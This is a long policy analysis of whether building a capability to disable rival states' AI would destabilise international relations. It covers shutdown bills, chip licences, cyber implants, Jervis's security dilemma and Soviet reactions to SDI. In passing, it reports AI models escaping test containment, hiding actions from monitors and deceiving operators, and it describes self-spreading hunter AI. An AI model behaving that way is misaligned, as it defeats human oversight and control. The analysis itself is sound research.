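# Would building a kill switch for rivals' AI itself destabilise international relations?

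## What an AI kill switch is and what destabilising means

An AI kill switch is a means of stopping an artificial intelligence system quickly. Refineries and chemical plants have long had similar emergency stops. American politicians were debating the idea for AI in 2024, and it became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when the public learned that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had reached the open internet during tests and broken into other companies' computers. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an August op-ed from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, reports that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days. Most Americans who call for a kill switch want one for domestic systems, so that a company can stop its own model or a government can order the company to do so.

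Some strategists want a state to be able to halt a rival's AI data centres, chips or training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) before the rival gains a decisive lead or loses control of its own systems. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a deterrence scheme in which rivals answer a bid for AI dominance with sabotage. This report uses "disabling capability" for any means by which one state can stop or damage another's AI development without the other's consent. The state that develops it is the builder, and the state whose AI it could stop is the target. The question for international politics is whether trying to build such a capability would bring arms racing and first strikes, even if it never worked.

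### Five devices with one name

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), find it unclear who would activate even a domestic kill switch and what it would shut off. When the switch is meant to work across borders, the term "kill switch" covers at least five devices, and a foreign government has reason to fear only some of them.

The mildest kind of kill switch is an emergency shutdown, which lets a developer or government stop AI systems under its own jurisdiction. OpenAI operates one. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff then have 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, or they must pause the activity.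 This is not a disabling capability, because OpenAI can stop only the systems it runs.

Chips that a supplier or regulator can turn off are harder to classify. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a stricter variant in which every data-centre chip would need a fresh message from the authorities each minute and would stop if none arrived. A regulator in Washington that can stop chips in Texas this way has an emergency shutdown, but the same power over chips that a Chinese company has bought and installed in China is a disabling capability, because the Chinese government never agreed to it. Beijing has already accused Nvidia, the American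 chipmaker, of selling chips with a similar mechanism, which Nvidia denies.

A cyber implant is code that one state hides in another's networks for later use. An implant placed to reach AI facilities, either in the data centre itself or in the power supply that feeds it, is a disabling capability. In February 2024 American security agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had hidden in the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications operators, in some cases for at least five years, so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. The agencies did not say that AI was the target, but an intruder who can switch off a substation can also cut the power it supplies to a data centre.

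A missile aimed at a data centre is also a kill switch, for example a conventional cruise missile programmed with the coordinates of a training site's substation and cooling plant. Any state with accurate long-range missiles already has a crude version. To build a switch out of them, it would have to learn which buildings hold the rival's main training run, keep that knowledge current, and plan the strike.

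A shared switch is a stopping mechanism that states agree in advance to have used on themselves. The United States and China might, for example, fit the chips in their largest data centres with licences that expire unless both governments renew them. One government could still abuse its power to withhold renewal, but a shared switch is not a disabling capability, because the state subject to it has consented. The hardware might be identical to the licensed chip that would alarm Beijing, but the two cases differ in who controls the mechanism and whether the state hosting the machines has agreed to it.

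### The shutdown proposals of 2026

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also begins with who controls the mechanism. It sorts kill switches by "intervention level", from the hardware and buildings that an AI system needs up to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control over the stop, who need not be the developer or the owner of the technology. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut the links between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire site. Anyone who issues a shutdown order therefore has to know where the incident comes from, the least disruptive action that would end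 it, who owns that action, and how to check that it worked. The paper is about American emergencies, but its point about ownership also applies abroad, since a chip supplier or network carrier may be in a different country from the model.

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down.

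The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after a "covered incident". These include unintended conduct by the system that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from its monitors, and loss of control more generally. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

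The bill expressly mentions foreign soil only once, in a power to conduct investigations outside the United States, "consistent with applicable law". Every shutdown order goes to the company that runs the system, and no clause gives the government a technical means of stopping anyone else's. The bill could still affect systems abroad indirectly in two ways. First, its definition of a covered company has no nationality test, so a foreign firm with enough revenue could fall under it, and the remedy would then be fines and lawsuits in American courts. Second, the duty to stop a model is not limited to servers on American soil, so a ministry in Riyadh or Paris that depended on an American model could lose it because of an incident in Ohio. That is a real worry for customers and allies, but it would not stop a rival from developing its own AI.

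The Senate's version is narrower. In mid-September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, brought forward an AI Emergency Button Act, apparently the Senate bill 5417 that Feldgoise and colleagues list among the year's proposals. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports in *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* that the bill would make AI firms build a shutdown button for their superintelligent models. As described, it is an emergency shutdown with no foreign reach. Senator Rand Paul's objection blocked Kennedy's request for unanimous consent. Days earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for a vote on any of its AI bills.

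California has gone further, though only in proposals. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend how the state could require one (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order itself requires no shutoff. Under the recommendations, published on 18 November, companies would develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves.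 These measures concern companies subject to California law. They could affect foreign customers in the same way as the House bill, but they give California no power over a foreign laboratory.

None of the proposals, then, is a disabling capability, but they do expose a gap that one might fill. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, sets out six escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control, from monitoring to disconnection from the electricity grid. According to the paper, disconnection might fail because backup generators keep the site running or because the system has found computing power outside American jurisdiction. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and that a global one is close to impossible. A government that takes rogue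 AI seriously will notice that its own switch works only within its borders, and may start to want one that also works abroad.

### Why frontier AI makes a target

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, is unusually concentrated, whereas much of a modern economy is hard to disable from outside because it is spread out and easy to repair. Developers train these models in a small number of large data centres, because the chips must exchange data constantly and distance slows the exchange. In 2024 the American company xAI put 100,000 Nvidia chips, worth a few billion dollars at tens of thousands of dollars each, into one site in Memphis. Newer sites are several times larger. Satellites can photograph the cooling plant and power lines of a site this size.

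Replacement is slow as well as costly. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and customers book its output far ahead. A large power transformer can take two years or more to arrive. American export rules also restrict what China can buy. A developer that lost its main site could therefore lose many months. Developers measure their leads in months, so that delay might decide who wins the race.

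The concentration applies much more to training than to use. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could run one are more numerous, smaller and less visible. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which the owner can copy and store elsewhere. When a developer publishes the weights, as the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI does with its Kimi models, nobody can recall them by striking the developer's data centre. Strategists want a disabling capability both to prevent a rival from gaining a lead and to stop a rogue system. It is fairly well suited to the first purpose because it could interrupt a rival's training run, but it would do little against a rogue system that had already copied itself to machines around the world.

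### Stability, preemption and prevention

"Destabilising" has a more exact meaning in strategic studies than in newspapers. A frightening weapon can still leave relations stable. Strategists consider two kinds of stability.

Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Missile submarines are the usual example. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could hope to find and sink all of the other's submarines at once, so striking first would not prevent retaliation, and neither side had to rush. Bombers parked in the open have the opposite effect, because the side that attacks first can destroy them.

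A little arithmetic shows how fear enters. Let *P* be the value to a state of a crisis in which nobody strikes, *F* the value of striking first, and *L* the value of waiting and being the victim. If the state believes that its opponent will strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth *pL* + (1 − *p*)*P*. Striking is the better choice when *F* exceeds that sum, which happens when

*p* > (*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *L*).

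Suppose that *P* is 100, *F* is 60 and *L* is 20. The state strikes only if it thinks an attack is more likely than not. If it comes to believe that its opponent can also wipe out its AI programme, so that *L* falls to −60, the threshold drops to one in four. The opponent's intentions have not changed, and the threshold depends on the values the frightened state itself assigns to these outcomes. The submarines make *F* no better than *L*, which raises the threshold to 1, so fear alone never justifies a strike.

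Arms-race stability exists when neither side gains by building more or faster in response to the other. It can fail even when no confrontation is expected. In the 1960s, each superpower's work on missile defence gave the other a reason to add warheads that could overwhelm it. The defences of the time worked badly, but each side planned for what the other's might become. In 1972 the two signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, partly to end that cycle.

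People often confuse two kinds of first strike that matter here. Preemption means striking because one believes an enemy attack is imminent. The textbook case is 5 June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, though historians still dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Prevention means striking now because one expects the balance of power to worsen later. Israel did this in June 1981, when it bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before the reactor had started up. Iraq was not about to attack, but Israel feared what it could do some years later.

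Both motives can arise with AI. A state has a motive for preemption if, during a crisis over Taiwan, it finds an implant in its training cluster and concludes that the builder is about to trigger it. Watching a rival pull ahead in AI month by month gives a state a motive for prevention, whether or not anyone has built a switch, though the switch may supply a tool for acting on that motive.

### The test and the six premises

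The instability caused by trying to build a kill switch is the difference in stability between two scenarios. In one, a state tries to build a kill switch and fails. It spends the money, recruits the people and perhaps plants some code, but never becomes able to stop a serious AI programme. In the other, it never tries. Everything else is the same in both, including the race for better models, export controls on chips, ordinary espionage, and the missiles and cyber units that great powers already have.

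Because the switch fails in this comparison, its supporters cannot count stopping a rogue AI in time as a benefit. Its critics have to show that a dedicated programme adds to existing dangers, which is harder than it looks because cruise missiles already threaten data centres. One possible added danger is that a government that would never order a missile strike, which is an open act of war, might be tempted by a switch it could use quietly and deniably.

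The argument that the attempt is destabilising then needs six premises.

1. **The target sees a threat whatever the builder intends.** The builder may sincerely want insurance against rogue AI and nothing else. The same tool would stop a healthy programme, and the target has to plan for that use. This is a case of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so that they respond. The premise would fail if builders could show convincingly that they had limited the tool to emergencies.

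2. **This holds even if the switch does not work.** The target cannot test the builder's device and must act on an estimate. It may also fear that a failed version will lead to a better one. If governments reliably discounted weak programmes, the premise would be wrong.

3. **Secrecy does not remove the fear.** Programmes leak, defenders find implants, and governments suspect what they cannot see. A perfectly kept secret would cause no alarm, but it would deter nobody either.

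4. **Fear creates reasons to strike first.** The target might attack the builder's cyber units, or the builder's own AI, before the switch is ready. The builder might use an implant early because it expects the target to find and remove it.

5. **Fear drives an arms race.** The target can harden its AI infrastructure, which means burying, dispersing, guarding or duplicating it. It can train faster and with less caution, so as to finish before anyone interferes. It can also build a switch of its own.

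6. **The harm exceeds both what the AI race already causes and what deterrence might save.** Write *H*₁ for the expected harm in the world of the failed attempt, before any credit for deterrence, *H*₀ for the expected harm in the world without an attempt, and *S* for the harm that deterrence averts. The claim is that *H*₁ − *H*₀ is greater than *S*.

The six claims are not equally important to the argument. First strikes and arms racing are separate routes to harm, and either would be enough if the harm were large. Secrecy matters only if the builder tries to hide the programme and succeeds for a time. The best way to defeat the whole argument is to attack either the claim that a useless switch still frightens people or the final weighing of harms against benefits.

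Those two are also in tension. If a target believes in a switch that does not work, it may hurry or lash out, but the same belief may lead it to hold back from a reckless bid for dominance. *S* can therefore be above zero even when the switch is worthless, and a critic who argues that the target will be afraid because it believes in the switch must also count the restraint that this belief may produce.

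## How a switch looks to the state it could disable

Before the First World War, Britain kept a navy large enough to protect the shipping lanes it depended on. The same ships could raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut it off from its colonies, so Germany had reason to fear them whatever Britain intended. The American political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), uses the case to illustrate the security dilemma. The British often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed. Their foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain "any nearer to Berlin".

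A government that builds a tool to stop rogue AI is in a similar position, and Jervis gives two reasons why even a sincere explanation would not reassure its rivals. Today's leaders cannot bind their successors, and a vulnerable state cannot safely wait to see what another state intends. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself because the Channel gave it time to respond. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbours' affairs. A country that trains its most advanced AI in a few large buildings is closer to Austria's position than to Britain's.

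### Jervis's four worlds

The dilemma varies in severity, and Jervis explains much of the variation with two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he divides into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset its rival's new weapons. If it must spend half as much as its rival, eight billion dollars of new weapons leads to a reply of four billion and a counter-reply of two, and the race dies out. If it must spend twice as much, spending grows with each round. The second question is about timing, and asks whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it already has or to absorb the other side's attack.

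The other variable is whether a rival can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. A state cannot invade with forts and fixed guns, so one that relies on them poses little threat. Most weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Britain's foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered that some weapons clearly belong to one category or the other, even if others do not, and Jervis largely agrees. When states can see the difference, peaceful ones can recognise one another, and they get a warning when another state starts buying offensive weapons.

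Jervis combines the variables into four worlds. He defines the advantage of attack in terms of armies and territory, but stopping a computer captures neither. For AI, an advantage for attack has to mean that halting a training run is easier than keeping it going. On that reading, the devices called "kill switches" do not all belong in the same one of Jervis's four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
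|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises tend to become wars. *Cyber implants; missiles aimed at exposed data centres* | The dilemma persists, but states can find policies they can all live with. *Missiles aimed at well-protected sites; supplier-controlled chips that the buyer can do without* |
| **The postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, usually with some warning. *No obvious example among the switches* | Doubly stable. *Emergency shutdowns; shared switches* |

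An emergency shutdown is easy to classify because it acts only on its owner's systems. A shared switch belongs in the same category as long as neither government can seize sole control of it. Chips that a foreign supplier can turn off are harder to classify. The buyer cannot tell the supplier's intentions from the licence, but if the mechanism is public, the buyer learns of it before installing anything and can look for another supplier. If the mechanism is hidden, the buyer gets no such warning, and the mechanism amounts to a hardware implant.

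Missiles and implants both fall into Jervis's worst category, but an implant would probably alarm its target more. Great powers bought their missiles for many purposes, so owning them is little evidence of a state's plans for anybody's AI. An implant in an AI developer's network can hardly have any purpose except to target that developer's AI. Jervis also observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and an implant depends on surprise because the target will remove the code once it finds it. A state might therefore show that it is peaceful by not planting implants.

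Jervis's example of the doubly dangerous world is Europe before 1914, where the danger came largely from a mistake. Leaders raced to mobilise first because they thought attackers had a great advantage, but trenches and machine guns turned out to favour defenders. A target that overrates the builder's power to stop its AI could face the same danger, even if its data centres were hard to disable.

### Breaking in to keep watch

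Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that peaceful states, like aggressors, need to enter foreign networks. This makes it hard for them to show peaceful intent by planting no implants. Unlike a missile, which can stay at home until a war begins, a cyber weapon that does precise damage usually requires its makers to enter the target's network well in advance, study it, and fit their code to what they find, sometimes after rehearsing on a replica. Planning for a war can therefore involve a break-in during peacetime, even if nobody wants that war.

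States also break into networks to defend themselves. Buchanan recounts an example from the documents Edward Snowden leaked. The National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence agency, was trying to stop a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. Its network defenders asked for help from the agency's own hackers, who traced the Chinese operators to the machines they worked from and broke into five of them. There they found the group's tools, source code and information about its future targets, including biographical details of senior White House officials. The agency could then block attacks before they arrived.

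If the Chinese operators had found the Americans in their machines, they could not have told from the intrusion that it was defensive. According to a summary published by Harvard's Belfer Center, defensive spying and preparation for attack differ in intent, not technique. Access gained for one purpose will also serve the other. Buchanan points out that the attackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino company needed no more access than a defensive intrusion requires. According to a Lawfare review of his book, watching for a conventional military attack is less provocative because satellites can observe an army from a distance.

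Monitoring a rival's AI is harder when the danger is that it goes rogue. Satellite images can show how many cooling units a Chinese data centre has, but not whether the model inside has begun to deceive its operators. A state building a kill switch would need to see the foreign developer's logs to get early warning of an accident, and without the developer's cooperation it would have to break in. Its detector would look like an implant even before it had built any means of stopping the model.

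Buchanan shows that a target could misread such an intrusion, but not that it would. All nations spy and know that others do, and China and the United States have entered each other's networks for decades without going to war over it. According to Buchanan, how a government interprets an intrusion depends on how far it trusts the intruder, how important the network is, and how threatening it finds intrusions in general. A government that believed AI would decide the balance of power would consider an AI developer's training cluster very important, which would make a misreading more likely. China and the United States would not trust each other enough to offset that risk.

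### A tool to stop rogue AI anywhere

A tool meant to stop a rogue AI wherever it has spread is the hardest kind for its builder to explain, because it must be designed to reach into other countries. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three such tools that the United States might conceivably use alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an extreme emergency in which an AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens both humanity and the survival of the American government.

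One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by nuclear warheads exploding far above the ground. The pulse induces a surge of voltage in wires and circuits. At its benchmark peak of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which can be enough to destroy small components. But each warhead would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the earth's land would take roughly 150 of them, with pauses of unknown length while the atmosphere recovered. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, so a data centre might survive while the power grid around it failed, and the AI might recover faster than the people fighting it. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

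He also writes that unless governments had talked beforehand and America had signalled its purpose credibly, the operation "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike", and nuclear-armed states might answer in kind. Officers in Moscow or Beijing would see American warheads in flight and have minutes to judge whether they would burst high in the sky or fall on missile silos. Even a government that fully believed the American explanation would still be under nuclear attack, because the pulse would wreck the electricity supply of the countries beneath it.

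A global internet shutdown would be less violent. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

- **Routing.** The large backbone networks could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks where to send traffic. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once.
- **Names.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses, and 12 organisations run the root servers on which it depends. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all 12 shut down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, though a capable AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
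- **Cables.** Cutting 10 to 20 of the largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but too many other routes exist to stop all of it.

Each method would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet to help them coordinate. To the Chinese government, a plan based on the root servers would look like one that America and its allies fully control. But a shutdown would do enormous damage to the American economy, which makes it a poor way to gain a lead over China, and a Chinese analyst could work that out without trusting anything the American government said.

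The last option is specialised tool AI. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, although they remain speculative and might escape control themselves. Both need advanced hacking abilities and a way to establish themselves in unfamiliar systems. But they are also the hardest option to tell apart from an ordinary cyberattack. A Chinese defender who caught one would find self-spreading American software breaking into Chinese computers, and would have little reason to think that its target was a rogue AI.

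Vermeer warns that a hunter AI may need as much independence as the AI it targets in order to win, and that restraints that keep it obedient may also make it lose. An American promise to use the hunter only against rogue AI would then depend on software that Americans might not fully control. Vermeer concludes more generally that no existing tool is likely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should coordinate before a crisis and put prevention first.

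### China, terrorists or a machine

RAND has also tested how officials might respond when they cannot tell a state's attack from a machine's. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from the spring of 2025. The 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former American officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it.

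In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with Beijing immediately to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards aggressive action.

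The exercise is modest evidence, because it consisted of two-hour discussions among Americans, with nobody playing China and no kill switch in the story. It does show how much can depend on a judgement that officials may have to make before they have the facts. A switch would force the target's leaders to make a similar judgement from the other side. If machines in several Chinese data centres failed on the same night, China's leaders would have to decide whether a rogue AI was attacking them, whether America was attacking the AI, or whether America was attacking China and using the AI as an excuse. Depending on their answer, they might make a telephone call or launch a counterattack.

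### Does the intention alone cause fear?

In the cases so far, the target could detect something, such as code in a network or warheads in flight. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), argues that a plan can do harm well before any device exists. He discusses "pivotal acts", single drastic acts that would move humanity off a dangerous course, and in particular an AI company that intends to use its future AI to shut down everyone else's projects by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will cause human extinction, had given burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, as his example of an act strong enough to work.

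If a company intends to disable its rivals' AI, Critch expects other laboratories to hear of it and fear that the company will destroy the world by mistake. They would then become more desperate to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The company would also need staff willing to violate other people's property and other states' borders, and its own chief executive might come to fear them. Critch would rather have many states and companies each build part of the protection. His example is a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters, installed separately in different jurisdictions, that would shut down equipment apparently running rogue AI.

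Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He thought Critch's version sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. An engineer asked what a system based in the United States would do about a rogue AI that appeared to be in China or Russia, and what would happen after a false alarm. Another commenter feared that a taboo on pivotal acts would leave humanity unprepared if one proved necessary. He argued that a project that avoids drastic action is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but that somebody else's AI might still cause one.

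None of them denied that a plan to disable others by force would frighten its targets. Yudkowsky said Critch's own scheme would also frighten any country that had not consented to it, and the commenter who feared a taboo thought that frightening the targets might be justified. Critch argues from motives, gives no historical example, and is discussing companies. Great powers already keep weapons ready for use against each other, so one more hostile plan should shock them less than it would shock a rival laboratory.

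Gladstone AI, an American firm that works on the security risks of advanced AI, started from similar premises but recommended a very different policy. In 2025 it called for "denial capabilities" against rival AI projects and presented them as stabilising. But a denial capability can restrain a rival only if the rival sees it as a threat. Gladstone and Critch can therefore agree that the target will see the switch as a threat but disagree about whether that threat will deter it.

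### Signals that an aggressor would not send

A builder with honest motives will want to reply that it can show them. Whether it can depends on what the signal costs. Let *b* be the value to the builder of having a calm target, *c*₁ the cost of a signal to a builder that wants only insurance, and *c*₂ the cost of the same signal to one that wants to cripple its rival. The signal separates them only if

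*c*₁ < *b* < *c*₂.

A defender and an aggressor can both easily give a speech about peaceful intentions, so both will, and the target learns nothing from it. An aggressor may also value calm more than a defender does, because a calm target guards itself less. In that case, a signal must be even harder for the aggressor to send if it is to help the target tell them apart.

Jervis discusses a close parallel in anti-submarine weapons, which threatened the missile submarines each superpower relied on for retaliation. A state that wanted to reassure its rival could give up hunting those submarines. That was awkward for the United States, which needed anti-submarine research to learn how safe its own submarines were and also expected to protect Atlantic shipping from Soviet submarines in a long war. Jervis thought it might still be worth giving up the ability to meet an unlikely threat to reassure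 Moscow. The builder of an AI switch faces the same kind of choice. It could accept less protection from rogue AI in return for looking less like an attacker.

The builder could, for example, make a hunter that recognises only its own country's models. That would still help if an American system escaped onto foreign servers, but it would be useless against a Chinese training run, so the restriction would remove nearly all of the hunter's value to an aggressor and only part of its value to a defender. The restriction would be hard to verify, because China would want to inspect the code, and anyone who has seen the code can evade it, including a rogue AI that steals a copy. The makers could also change the hunter's list of targets with an update. Buchanan notes that cyber weapons tailored to one network are hard to retarget, but a hunter that has to adapt to unfamiliar systems would lack that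 limitation.

Advance warning is another possible signal of defensive intent. An aggressor depends on surprise, whereas a defender could warn Beijing and lose perhaps an hour, plus run the risk that the AI would intercept the warning. However, an aggressor could also promise to give warning, since the promise requires little until it has to be kept. It requires more if the two governments set up the channel beforehand, rehearse together and agree on what evidence would show that an AI has gone rogue. These preparations would show the target what the builder's operation looks like, making a surprise attack under the same pretext harder.

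A builder can also signal that its switch is only for emergencies by leaving itself exposed to the damage. A tool that would harm its own AI industry as badly as its rival's is of little use for winning a race, so an internet shutdown is more believable as an emergency measure than a precise implant would be. Jervis explains that in nuclear deterrence, when neither side could protect its cities, a move to protect one's own counted as offensive because it freed the state to attack. Similarly, a builder that buried its own data centres while preparing to stop other people's would undermine the signal, even if burying them was a sensible protection against theft or sabotage.

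The builder could reassure the target most convincingly by installing the stopping mechanism only at home, or by giving the state that hosts the machines a veto over its use. An aggressor would gain nothing from such a tool, and a defender could still stop its own AI. But the first arrangement is an emergency shutdown and the second is a shared switch. A builder that wants to keep a disabling capability for itself can offer only partial signals. The target cannot check most of them, and a later government could reverse them. Limits that depend on software would be the easiest to undo. Hardware and the location of equipment take longer to change, and formal promises could make changing them politically harder. These limits might reduce the target's alarm, but it would still have to plan for the tool being used against its own AI programme.

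## Whether a switch that does not work can still cause alarm

The target of a kill switch cannot test it, and the builder may not know whether it works either. The builder's engineers can rehearse on a replica of a Chinese training cluster, but they could be sure only by attacking the real one. Critics of kill switches think this uncertainty is enough to make relations more dangerous, even if the switch is useless.

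### How a useless device does harm

A switch that does not work could still do harm in three ways. The target may believe that it works or soon will. The builder may believe the same and take risks it would otherwise avoid. The preparations may also provoke the target, whether or not anyone believes the switch works.

A kill switch that does not work can still do damage if its builder believes in it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American officials give their implant a 70% chance of halting a Chinese training run. They value success at 200 and a failed attempt, which China would notice, at −300. They expect to gain 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300 = 50, so in a crisis they use it. If the true chance is 5%, the expected result is 0.05 × 200 − 0.95 × 300 = −275, and they have most likely attacked China without stopping its AI. The 70% estimate comes from the agency that built the implant, which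 has good reason to be optimistic about its own work.

Preparing a kill switch can alarm a rival even when nobody believes the switch would work. A programme to disable data centres starts by locating them, mapping their power supply and entering their networks, and it can do all of this even if it never manages to disable them. American agencies raised the alarm about Volt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group, because of the access it had gained, although they did not accuse it of switching anything off. A list of substations compiled for a failed cyber weapon can still be used to target cruise missiles. In that case the rival is more exposed than before, and its alarm is partly justified.

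### How likely the threat has to be

The target's own belief is the hardest of the three to judge, because "alarm" covers everything from buying generators to going to war. A simple model separates them. Let *p* be the probability that the switch works and that the builder uses it. Let *L* be the loss the target would then suffer (a positive number this time), and *c* the cost of a response that would prevent the loss. The target gains by responding when

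*pL* > *c*.

In a purely illustrative case, the loss is 1,000, a hedge such as backup power and a second site costs 20, and a war to destroy the builder's capability costs 600. The hedge is then worthwhile once *p* exceeds 2%, and the war only once *p* exceeds 60%.

Those thresholds are far apart, and *p* is the probability that the switch works multiplied by the probability that Washington would use a working one. If Chinese analysts put the first at one in five and the second at one in four, *p* is 5%. The expected loss is then 50, which is more than twice what is needed to justify the hedge but far too little to justify war. To justify war, both probabilities would have to be around 80%. A switch that may not work should therefore be much more likely to lead to hedging than to war.

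A hedge also makes war less attractive. If backup power and a second site would prevent only half the loss, they are worth buying only when *p* is above 4%. But once the target has them, a war could prevent at most the remaining 500 of loss and would cost 600, so the target would do better not to start a war even if it were certain of being attacked.

The reassuring part of the example depends heavily on *L*. Some governments may come to think that advanced AI will decide whether they survive as great powers, which would raise *L*. If *L* is 10,000 and the costs stay the same, hedging is worthwhile above a probability of 0.2% and war above 6%. The war threshold is still thirty times the hedging threshold, because war costs thirty times as much, but a frightened intelligence service could easily arrive at an estimate of 6%. The model also assumes that the war would succeed and that the other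 side would wait for it, so it leaves out the fear of being struck first.

Hedging is poor evidence of fear. A government that buys the hedge for 20 shows only that it puts *p* above 2%. If it wanted a second data centre anyway, the hedge costs it almost nothing extra, and buying it shows almost nothing about how likely it thinks the threat is. The historical cases are therefore harder to interpret than they seem.

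### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to intercept Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, studied lasers and interceptors, many of which would be placed in orbit. The United States never built the system, and the analyst Pavel Podvig (2013) judges that the programme never produced anything resembling a workable defence. This makes SDI a fairly close match for a kill switch that does not work.

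Even a missile defence that let some missiles through worried Moscow, because if the United States struck first and destroyed most Soviet missiles on the ground, its defences would have to stop only the survivors. Podvig notes in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. An AI kill switch that only partly worked might have a similar use. Stopping half of a rival's chips for a week would not win an AI race, but it might matter a good deal in the first week of a war.

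Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. The response began slowly. The Soviet Military Industrial Commission scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could link none of them to Reagan's speech. A commission under Evgeny Velikhov then concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons before about 2000. The Soviet Union had already spent years working on high-power lasers for missile defence, and had closed the programme in 1978 because the lasers could not do the job.

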